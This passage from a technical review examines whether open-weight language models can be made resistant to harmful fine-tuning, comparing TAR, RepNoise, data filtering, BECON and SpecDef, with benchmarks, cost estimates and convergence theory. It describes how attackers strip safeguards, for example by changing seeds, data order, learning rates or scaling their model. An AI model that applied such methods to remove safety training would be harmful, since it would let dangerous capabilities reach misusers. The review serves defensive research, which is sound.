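Qi and colleagues began by repeating three of the TAR developers' 1,000-step attacks, using the developers' code. In the original results, two of these attacks had failed completely, and the third had raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions to about 45%. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The published figures fell within the range of their results, but the most successful run of every attack raised accuracy above 60%, not far below the 70% the model scored before TAR.

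RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. Qi and colleagues repeated those tests too, changing only the order of the examples. In two of three settings, the worst of five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

Other small changes had similar effects. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library, the attacks generally became more successful and varied less from run to run. None of these changes involved designing an attack specifically to defeat the defence.

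They also examined why TAR had resisted some attacks. They found extremely large gradients in the first few steps of fine-tuning, even though simulating a single step favours a plateau, where the harmful gradient is small. The loss rose sharply, and they suspect that the resulting large updates damaged the model. Some of TAR's resistance may therefore come from unstable fine-tuning, and attacks that avoided this instability recovered most of the knowledge.

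The knowledge was apparently still in the model. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning a TAR model on the supposedly harmless biology text from its own training largely restored its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. The TAR result is weaker evidence because that text may have contained dangerous material. TAR's developers found such material in the supposedly harmless training text of their first release.

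These results refute the claim that TAR withstands thousands of steps, but not the narrower claim that it withstands a few hundred. TAR's developers later reported that it withstands 500 steps of most attacks but does not reliably withstand 1,000, so the two groups now largely agree.

### Searching for the strongest attack

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Eight change the model's weights, two of them by fine-tuning on harmless data, and the ninth alters the model's internal activations while it runs. For every pairing of a model and an attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings and kept the result $a(\theta)$ that solved

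$$\max_{a}\ \text{Harm}\big(a(\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Ability}\big(a(\theta)\big)\ge 0.9\,\text{Ability}(\theta)$$

StrongREJECT measures harm by scoring, from 0 to 1, how fully and convincingly the model answers harmful requests. Ability is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning. The limit matters because an attack can also destroy much of the model's ability. Without the limit, the search found an attack on Qwen3-8B that raised the harmfulness score but lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

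With the limit in place, the worst attack on each of the 21 models scored above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences released by other researchers. The table compares the undefended model with the two defended versions that showed any improvement. The second harmfulness column shows the average over the malicious attacks, as rated by a different automatic scorer.

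| Model | Harmfulness, worst attack | Average harmfulness, second scorer | MMLU-Pro before any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.88 | 0.76 | 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.70 | 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | 0.41 | 18% |

CRL trains the model to keep its activations on harmful text separate from those on harmless text. It did little against malicious attacks but helped somewhat against accidental damage. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model's harmfulness averaged 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without a defence.

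TAR came first on both measures of harmfulness, but by very different margins. The main scorer is a general language model that follows a written marking scheme, and the second is a smaller model trained to imitate such scores. TAR nearly halved average harmfulness as rated by the second scorer. Hossain and colleagues do not establish which scorer is more accurate for TAR.

TAR's loss of general ability is clearer. Some of its answers on MMLU-Pro were marked wrong only because of their format, but more lenient marking raised its score only to 24%. The limit on lost ability is set relative to each model's own starting score, so an attacker who breaks TAR gets a harmful model with little general ability, but the model is just as weak for ordinary users.

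Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models with about 8 billion parameters, using the default settings from the original papers:

- **TAR** lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.
- **Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD** ended within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
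- **CTRL and T-Vaccine** left harmfulness at 0.70 or more, and reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama models from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%.

Ranking the defences by harmfulness alone would therefore be misleading, because a defence can score well by making the model useless. The damage from CTRL may be due to a flaw in the set-up, since ordinary training on the same data did similar damage.

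Training against a simulated attack can work when the real attack is about as strong as the one the defender prepared for. In a further experiment, Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and very little harmful data. Booster lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against a full-strength attack, the same defences left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher.

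The benchmark is a harsh test of TAR in one respect, because it measures whether models refuse harmful requests, and in its developers' own tests TAR was much less effective at protecting refusal than at restricting knowledge.

### Continuing one attack

Zloczower and colleagues made the attack longer without otherwise changing it. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. Each run went through the same 9,000 harmful examples three times. They measured harmfulness at 21 points along each run, using the second of the two scorers in *TamperBench*, and ran the same attacks on the undefended models.

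All 72 runs made the released model more harmful. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. The attack can also improve the model's general ability. At the same learning rate, Llama-2 with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393 in harmfulness and from 45% to 54% in average accuracy on four general tests.

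However, even a slight increase makes a model more harmful than at release, and a rise of 0.022 hardly counts as a successful attack. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness on Zephyr-7B below 0.07 in all three runs. VAA trains the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights, with extra attention to the safety examples that the model is most likely to forget. It also made this model much less capable. The VAA version scored 42.5% on the general tests at release, compared with 66.4% for ordinary Zephyr.

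In other runs, the attacker made the model harmful only by also damaging its general abilities. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 at the highest learning rate, while accuracy on the general tests fell from 45.5% to 25.5%. An attacker could stop earlier, but would have to find a point where the model is harmful enough and still useful.

Despite its many runs, the experiment is a limited test of simulated attacks. Only two of the six defences, Booster and CTRAP, simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model, and each simulates a single step. The experiment did not include TAR, which simulates 64 steps, or Patcher, which simulates 300. It also used only one random seed per setting and one dataset for all the attacks. So the results show that six current defences wear off under longer training, but not how much a long simulation would slow this.

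Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness throughout an attack, because the attacker decides when to stop. They cite earlier advice on testing defences, which is to treat an attack as long enough only if doubling its length brings no further success. *TamperTest* applies their recommendation in a benchmark that monitors the model throughout fine-tuning and combines the measurements into one figure, the tamper resistance integral.

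Some attacks need no fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources, so resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance.

### Leaving the knowledge out

An alternative is to make sure the model never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, and for some of them filtered out documents related to biological threats. They flagged suspect documents using a list of technical terms. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training. A milder version passed the flagged documents in the final stage of training to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering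 added less than 1% to the training computation.

This method does not simulate an attack. It makes the attacker's task harder because the attacker must teach the model knowledge it lacks, whereas with TAR or RepNoise the attacker may only need to uncover knowledge the model already has. The time needed to teach the model should depend less on the details of the attack than TAR's resistance does.

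The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biological-threat text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as more than ten times the resistance of existing post-training defences. They found no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's activations on harmful text. Qi and colleagues found that RepNoise also failed the same kind of test.

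*Deep Ignorance* also points to a flaw in the usual biosecurity test. Choosing the longest answer to every question scores 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The flaw makes some earlier results harder to interpret. Qi and colleagues, for example, found that the first TAR release scored near 25% in the standard format but over 45% when they asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format. The model may have kept dangerous knowledge or become better at spotting likely answers. Scores above 60% after fine-tuning are harder to explain by skill at spotting likely answers.

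The comparison with TAR is indirect. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test TAR because its training was delicate and took a lot of compute, and because other researchers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, both alone and combined with training against disturbed activations. They consider the combined method similar to TAR, but its simulated attacker changes activations instead of fine-tuning the weights. As with TAR's first results, the evidence that the filtered models resist attack comes from the people who built them. Their attacks used more steps and more distinct examples than those in any earlier study that they found.

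Filtering did not help when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, because filtered models could use the passage as well as ordinary models could. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can already search for the information may gain little from having a model read it.

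Filtering also has to happen before pre-training, so it can't protect an existing model. It suits knowledge that only a small share of documents contains. It is less clear how filtering would stop a model from writing abuse or fraudulent messages, which mostly require ordinary language skills.

### What the extra cost is worth

Defenders can accept much of this evidence and still think their methods worthwhile. Henderson and colleagues aimed to make harmful use require more effort and resources, and Qi and colleagues agree that such defences may do this in some cases. They compare a well-described defence to a safe rated TL-15. The buyer knows that the safe won't hold forever, but that it is certified to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

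By this standard, the useful measure is how much more effort a successful attack takes on the defended model than on the undefended one. In most of the 72 runs by Zloczower and colleagues, harmfulness rose within the first pass through the data, over about the same amount of training as for the undefended model. The defences often limited how harmful the model became, but usually added little delay. The comparison is rough, because the early measurements come from the start of a long run and do not show how quickly a short attack could succeed.

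Each 10,000-step attack on filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two processors, which the forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates would cost roughly $200. An attack on TAR took 1,000 steps on a model of similar size. Even at $200 per run, the five tries that Qi and colleagues made would cost an attacker $1,000. That could deter a curious user, but almost no one with a serious plan. These figures leave out the attacker's time and skill, which, according to the post, should matter less as AI systems get better at this kind of engineering.

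The cost of removing a safeguard also falls over time. If it drops by a factor of $r$ each year, removal must cost at least $B\,r^{T}$ today to stay above a budget $B$ for the next $T$ years. The post uses an $r$ of about 1.4 for cheaper computing hardware at the same performance, and about 4.2 when better algorithms are included. The table applies both rates to an attacker with $10,000 and a safeguard that must last three years.

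| Yearly fall in cost | Cost of removal needed today | Multiple of $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | $27,000 | 137 |
| 4.2 times | $741,000 | 3,700 |

The lower rate is probably the better guide to the cost of attacking a model that is already public. The higher rate includes algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed to train a new model to a given level but doesn't necessarily make an old model cheaper to fine-tune. Even at the lower rate, current safeguards fall short by a factor of more than 100.

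The higher rate shortens the time that even a perfect safeguard would be useful, because an attacker will not pay more to remove a safeguard than to train an equivalent model from scratch. Henderson and colleagues built the same limit into their definition of task blocking. The post gives the example of Evo 2, a DNA sequence model that cost an estimated $10 million to train. The cost of training an equivalent would fall below $100,000 in three to four years at the higher rate, and in nearly fourteen years at the lower rate. A perfect safeguard might still last long enough for other protections to be put in place.

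Delaying attackers helps less if they share their results. Once one person removes a safeguard and publishes the altered parameters, everyone else can use them without repeating the work. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. The protection therefore depends on how much effort the attack takes the most capable person willing to share, unless the people most likely to cause harm can't find or use what others have published.

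The $200 estimate for removing a safeguard comes from a model with about 7 billion parameters, and larger models may be harder to attack. The post assumes that the cost of removal grows as

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{k}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $C_0$ is the cost for a model of size $N_0$. Starting from $200 at 7 billion parameters, a model with 700 billion would reach the $27,000 in the table if $k$ were about 1.07. This is less demanding than it sounds, because each step of fine-tuning costs roughly in proportion to the size of the model, so $k$ would be about 1 even if the attacker needed the same number of steps. For a model with 70 billion parameters, however, $k$ would have to be about 2.1, which means that the number of steps would also have to grow faster than the model.

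Larger models could instead need fewer steps, since they tend to learn more from each example. The post's author knew of no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size. The closest evidence is a small test by Hossain and colleagues on undefended models. The same type of attack raised harmfulness to 0.93 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and to 0.83 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

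## Can theory guarantee that fine-tuning will be slow or fail?

Tests can cover only some of the attacks that an attacker might try, so a proof that fine-tuning must be slow would be worth more than another successful test. The simplest case to analyse is a harmful loss with one parameter, $\tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, which has curvature $a$ and its minimum at zero. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\alpha a$, so after $K$ steps the loss is

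$$\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(K)})=(1-\alpha a)^{2K}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(0)})$$

If $\alpha a=0.01$, 28% of the loss remains after 64 steps, the length of TAR's simulated attack, but only about 0.004% remains after 500. For half the loss to remain after 500 steps, $\alpha a$ would have to be about 14 times smaller. Resistance during the simulated steps therefore doesn't guarantee resistance after them, and it did wear off in the 72 runs by Zloczower and colleagues. The calculation illustrates this but doesn't prove it, because real networks don't have quadratic losses. On a plateau, for example, the loss can stay high for many steps and then fall quickly.

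The attacker also chooses the learning rate $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1/a$, a single step reaches the minimum whatever the curvature $a$, so a defender can't slow this attacker by changing $a$. A single step generally can't do this in a model with many parameters, because the same learning rate applies to directions with different curvatures.

### The condition number

In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, each step multiplies the error by $1-\alpha\sigma$. If $\alpha$ exceeds $2/\sigma$, the error grows with every step. The direction with the greatest curvature therefore limits the learning rate, and at that rate the parameters move slowly in the directions with the least curvature. The condition number measures the imbalance:

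$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

With $\alpha=1/\sigma_{\max}$, the error in the slowest direction shrinks by a factor of $1-1/\kappa$ per step.

| Condition number | Error left after 64 steps | Error left after 500 steps | Steps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7 |
| 100 | 53% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 1,000 | 93.8% | 60.6% | 693 |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 95% | 6,931 |

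The number of steps grows in proportion to $\kappa$. A defender who could make $\kappa$ very large for the harmful task while keeping it small for other tasks would not need to simulate an attack.

### Immunising a linear model

Zheng and colleagues turn this idea into a definition for an attacker who trains only a new last layer, $w$, on top of the released feature extractor. For a linear extractor with parameter matrix $\theta$ and a squared loss, the Hessian with respect to $w$ is proportional to $\theta^\top K_H\theta$, where $K_H$ is the covariance matrix of the harmful task's inputs. $K_P$ is the corresponding matrix for the original task. The extractor is immunised if it meets three conditions:

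1. The harmful task is much worse conditioned with the extractor than without it: $\kappa(\theta^\top K_H\theta)\gg\kappa(K_H)$.
2. The original task is no worse conditioned: $\kappa(\theta^\top K_P\theta)\le\kappa(K_P)$.
3. A last layer trained on the frozen extractor still does about as well on the original task as a model trained in full.

Suppose the inputs have two directions. The harmful task has curvatures of 100 and 1 along them, and the original task has 1 and 100, so both condition numbers are 100. An extractor that stretches the first direction tenfold multiplies the curvature along it by 100. The harmful task then has curvatures of 10,000 and 1, which give a condition number of 10,000, while the original task has curvatures of 100 and 100, which give a condition number of 1. If both tasks had started with curvatures of 100 and 1, the same stretch would have raised both condition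 numbers to 10,000.

A linear extractor meets the third condition if and only if its matrix is invertible, because it then keeps all the information about the inputs, including what the harmful task needs. The best last layer for the harmful task is therefore as good as before, and the defence only affects how long gradient descent takes to find it.

Training minimises the original task's loss plus two regularisers, one for each of the first two conditions. When the Hessian has full rank, they amount to

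$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma_{\max}^2-\overline{\sigma^2}\big),\qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}=\frac{2}{\overline{\sigma^2}-\sigma_{\min}^2}$$

where $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the mean of the squared curvatures. The first applies to the original task and reaches zero when all the curvatures are equal. The second applies to the harmful task and falls as the smallest curvature drops further below the rest. It also falls when all the curvatures grow together, which leaves $\kappa$ unchanged, so a low value doesn't by itself show that the harmful task is badly conditioned.

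Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on $\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}$ lowers the original task's condition number and that a small enough step on $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ raises the harmful task's. The proof requires the largest curvature to be unique in the first case and the smallest in the second, and the step must include a correction for the covariance of the inputs. It treats each regulariser alone, but training combines both with the original task's loss, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may not carry over. The theorem also sets no minimum for the condition number that training will reach, so a defender can't use it to work out how many steps an attack will need.

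### How much worse the conditioning became

The first test used records of house sales with 79 input variables. The original task was to predict plot size, and predicting the price stood in for the harmful task. The table gives the factor by which each method multiplied each of the two condition numbers. It then gives the first factor divided by the second, which Zheng and colleagues use as their overall score.

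| Method | Harmful task | Original task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ only | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 |
| IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Direct optimisation of both condition numbers | 1.5 | 0.016 | 93 |
| Both regularisers | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356 |

The first column is the relevant one for slowing an attacker, because the score also rises when the original task gets easier. Direct optimisation scored 93 because it made the original task much easier, although it made the harmful task only 1.5 times worse conditioned. With both regularisers, about half of the improvement in the score (on a logarithmic scale) also comes from the original task.

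Zheng and colleagues tested all 90 ordered pairs of handwritten digits, with one digit to recognise and the other to block. The full method succeeded on every pair by their score, while direct optimisation failed on 32. The harmful condition number rose about sixfold on average.

They also tried the method on two deep image classifiers, which the theory does not cover, and changed only the last blocks of each network. When the harmful task was classifying car models, the condition number rose 2.4 times on ResNet-18 and 7.9 times on a vision transformer. When the task was sorting photographs by country, it rose 3.3 and 20.9 times, respectively. ResNet-18 lost 3 to 6 points of accuracy on ImageNet, while the transformer gained 1 to 1.4 points.

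If the number of steps grows in proportion to $\kappa$, these networks would slow an attacker by a factor of between 2 and 21, which is a modest delay when an ordinary attack takes a few minutes. The attacker in these tests trains only the last layer, and the theory gives no reason to expect the same delay when an attacker fine-tunes the whole network. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on ResNet-18 and found that on some datasets it gave little protection even in the original set-up, and less when the attacker's set-up differed.

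### Why a large condition number is not enough

The usual convergence formula gives an upper limit on the attacker's remaining distance from the harmful optimum:

$$\|\theta^{(t)}-\theta^*\|^2\le\Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{t}\,\|\theta^{(0)}-\theta^*\|^2$$

Nguyen and colleagues point out that the distance can fall quickly even when its upper limit falls slowly. A large condition number therefore doesn't guarantee slow fine-tuning, although a small one does guarantee fast fine-tuning.

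For example, suppose two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.0001, so that $\kappa=10{,}000$, and fine-tuning starts at a distance of 1 from the minimum in each. With $\alpha=1$, the first step removes all the error in the steep direction and 99.99% of the loss, but almost none of the error in the flat direction. For the flat direction to contribute half of the initial loss, the start would have to be 100 times as far from the minimum in that direction as in the steep one.

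A defender instead needs a lower bound on the harmful loss, which Nguyen and colleagues derive. The bound is a term that decays slowly when $\kappa$ is large, minus a weighted sum of the squared gradient lengths along the attack. This sum can cancel the first term, so the bound guarantees slow progress only if the harmful gradients also stay small. This agrees with the earlier finding that one simulated step favours a plateau, but here the gradients must stay small throughout the attack. A defender can measure them only at the released parameters and along simulated attacks.

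The proof assumes positive curvature everywhere and plain gradient descent on the full dataset. Under those assumptions, flatness and conditioning are closely linked, because the harmful loss can exceed its minimum by at most $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_h\|^2/(2\sigma_{\min})$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the least curvature. If the loss is 1 above its minimum and the gradient has length 0.03, the least curvature is at most 0.00045. The theory doesn't cover the plateau in the earlier example, because the curvature there is negative at the starting point.

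In practice, flatness contributed more than conditioning. In the test where the flatness penalty cut harmful answers from 23.9% to 10.4%, the terms that enlarge the condition number, used alone, cut them only to 20.1%. The difference may be partly due to a crude estimate of curvature. Computing the full Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model is infeasible, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate its extreme curvatures from the gradient lengths of small groups of examples.

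They also attacked their combined method, BECON, with harmful data alone. The table gives the percentage of malicious prompts that Llama-2-7B answered harmfully after LoRA fine-tuning.

| Epochs of attack | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

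BECON gave almost complete protection for ten epochs but almost none after fifty. Raising the learning rate fivefold had a similar effect, increasing harmful answers after five epochs from 1.0% to 34.3%. Nguyen and colleagues say their theory predicts this, since more steps and larger steps both weaken the lower limit.

### Controlling curvature through the weights

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, try to make the greatest curvature so large that no usable learning rate remains. They start from a standard result that gradient descent can bring the gradient's length below $\epsilon$ in about

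$$\left(\frac{L\,\|\theta^{(0)}-\theta^*\|}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

steps, where $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature. Accelerated methods depend on $L$ too, but only through its square root when the loss is convex. A tenfold increase in $L$ therefore multiplies the first figure by 100 and the second by about 3.

They consider three ways to delay an attacker. A defender could trap the model in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare in large networks, hard to find and easy to escape with some added noise. The defender could also increase the distance to the harmful solution, but pre-trained parameters are usually close to good solutions for many tasks, and earlier attempts to do this failed. The remaining option is to change $L$.

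To control it, they use the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Many blocks of a network's Hessian are products $ABC$ in which $B$ is a weight matrix, while $A$ and $C$ depend on the data and the other layers. Rosati and colleagues prove that

$$\sigma_1(H)\ \ge\ \sigma_r(A)\,\sigma_1(B)\,\sigma_s(C)\,\cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2$$

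Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value, $r$ and $s$ index singular values of the other two factors, and the angles measure how closely the directions each matrix stretches align with those of its neighbour. A defender can raise the greatest curvature as far as desired by raising $\sigma_1(B)$, as long as the other factors aren't zero, but the result gives no guarantee if a cosine is zero.

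The model's outputs need not change. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, with $a=b=1$. Setting $a=100$ and $b=0.01$ gives the same outputs, but for an input of 1 and a squared loss, the curvature with respect to $b$ rises from 1 to 10,000. The learning rate now has to stay below about 0.0002. The same limit applies to any other parameter with a curvature of 1, so that parameter learns as slowly as the last row of the first table suggests.

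Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), does this for a few layers of a large network. It multiplies the largest singular values of the chosen weight matrices by a large factor and compensates elsewhere in the model. It runs once before release, needs no harmful data, and took less than 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model. Many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about $10^{-6}$ because the updates are too small. A large enough multiplier makes training unstable at every rate above that.

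The theory strictly guarantees only the increase in curvature. The formulas for the number of steps are worst-case limits on how long gradient descent may take, so the objection to the condition-number formula applies to them too. The case that SpecDef stops fine-tuning therefore also depends on experiments.

### What the experiments found

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned protected models to relearn biosecurity knowledge, using several learning rates and three random seeds. They counted the steps until accuracy passed 60% or the model broke down, which they defined as its perplexity doubling. ELM, in the table, is an unlearning method.

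| Defence | Accuracy before attack | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ | Rate $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20% | 120 steps | 23 steps | 20 steps |
| TAR | 29% | 31% after 510 steps | 66 steps | 66 steps |
| ELM and SpecDef, multiplier 10,000 | 20% | Broke down by step 10 | Broke down by step 10 | Broke down by step 10 |

TAR withstood fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate but not at the higher ones, so testing only at that rate could have made it look secure. SpecDef left the attacker with a broken model at every rate. It also prevented an image generator from relearning to produce nudity, while IMMA reduced the amount of nudity by 63%.

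The defence works only if the multiplier is large enough. With a multiplier of 1,000, an attack on Llama-3.1-8B at the lowest rate finished in about 33 steps, compared with 293 on the undefended model, and reached a higher average harmfulness score, although at least one of the three runs broke down. The two-number network shows how the defence can speed up an attack, because the gradient with respect to $b$ grows along with the curvature. With a multiplier of one million, every run broke down and harmfulness stayed below 0.05. Three optimisers that account for curvature or the geometry of the weights also failed at large multipliers, though one of them still succeeded at 1,000.

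The protected model is about as capable as before, with scores on four general tests changing by at most one point. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, because it doesn't distinguish between tasks. It would fail the second of Zheng and colleagues' conditions, and a user could not adapt the model to medical records or a new language. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later work might tie particular singular values to particular kinds of data.

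### The limit against an informed attacker

Rosati and colleagues also prove that, if the inputs are bounded and the network's other components are well behaved, a defender can raise the greatest curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. They then show that an attacker who understands this defence can restore fast fine-tuning of any model it protects, though the attacker must then train a larger model. The extra size grows in proportion to the number of protected layers, but only logarithmically with the defender's multiplier.

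Rosati and colleagues measured this overhead on a model with 360 million parameters, after protecting all its layers. With a multiplier of 100,000, the attacker had to train a model about four times as large as the protected one. With a multiplier of ten million, it had to be about ten times as large, and memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes. The overhead per protected layer was higher than when only one layer was protected, which they attribute to large values compounding across layers. But making the multiplier 100 times as large made the attacker's model only 2.5 times as large. The overhead could stop someone with little skill or hardware, but they say it would not stop a well-resourced attacker, and they conclude that controlling the speed of convergence can't make open-weight models secure.

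They instead recommend such methods for preventing accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing a model's safeguards. SpecDef suits even this purpose poorly, because people who remove safeguards by accident are usually trying to fine-tune the model for something harmless.

The conclusion is less certain for methods other than SpecDef. The formal result covers changes that raise the greatest curvature and leave the outputs nearly the same, whereas TAR and BECON change what the model computes and rely partly on flatness. Rosati and colleagues argue that flat regions are unlikely to help because they allow larger learning rates. BECON protected the model well at a low learning rate and much less at a higher one, which is consistent with this argument.

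The argument applies less clearly to filtering the pre-training data. Rosati and colleagues dismiss distance from the harmful solution as a way to delay attackers because pre-trained models already start close to it, but a model that never saw the dangerous material may start further away. In their tests, the strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* stayed below 60% for 510 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and passed it after about 126 steps at $3\times10^{-5}$. That is far short of the 10,000 steps its developers reported, though the test differed and the filtered model already scored 41% before the attack. At the highest learning rate, it still took longer to reach 60% than any other earlier defence they tested; the next best, TAR, took 66 steps. The comparison is rough because the filtered model differs in architecture and training history from the Llama models used for the other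 defences.
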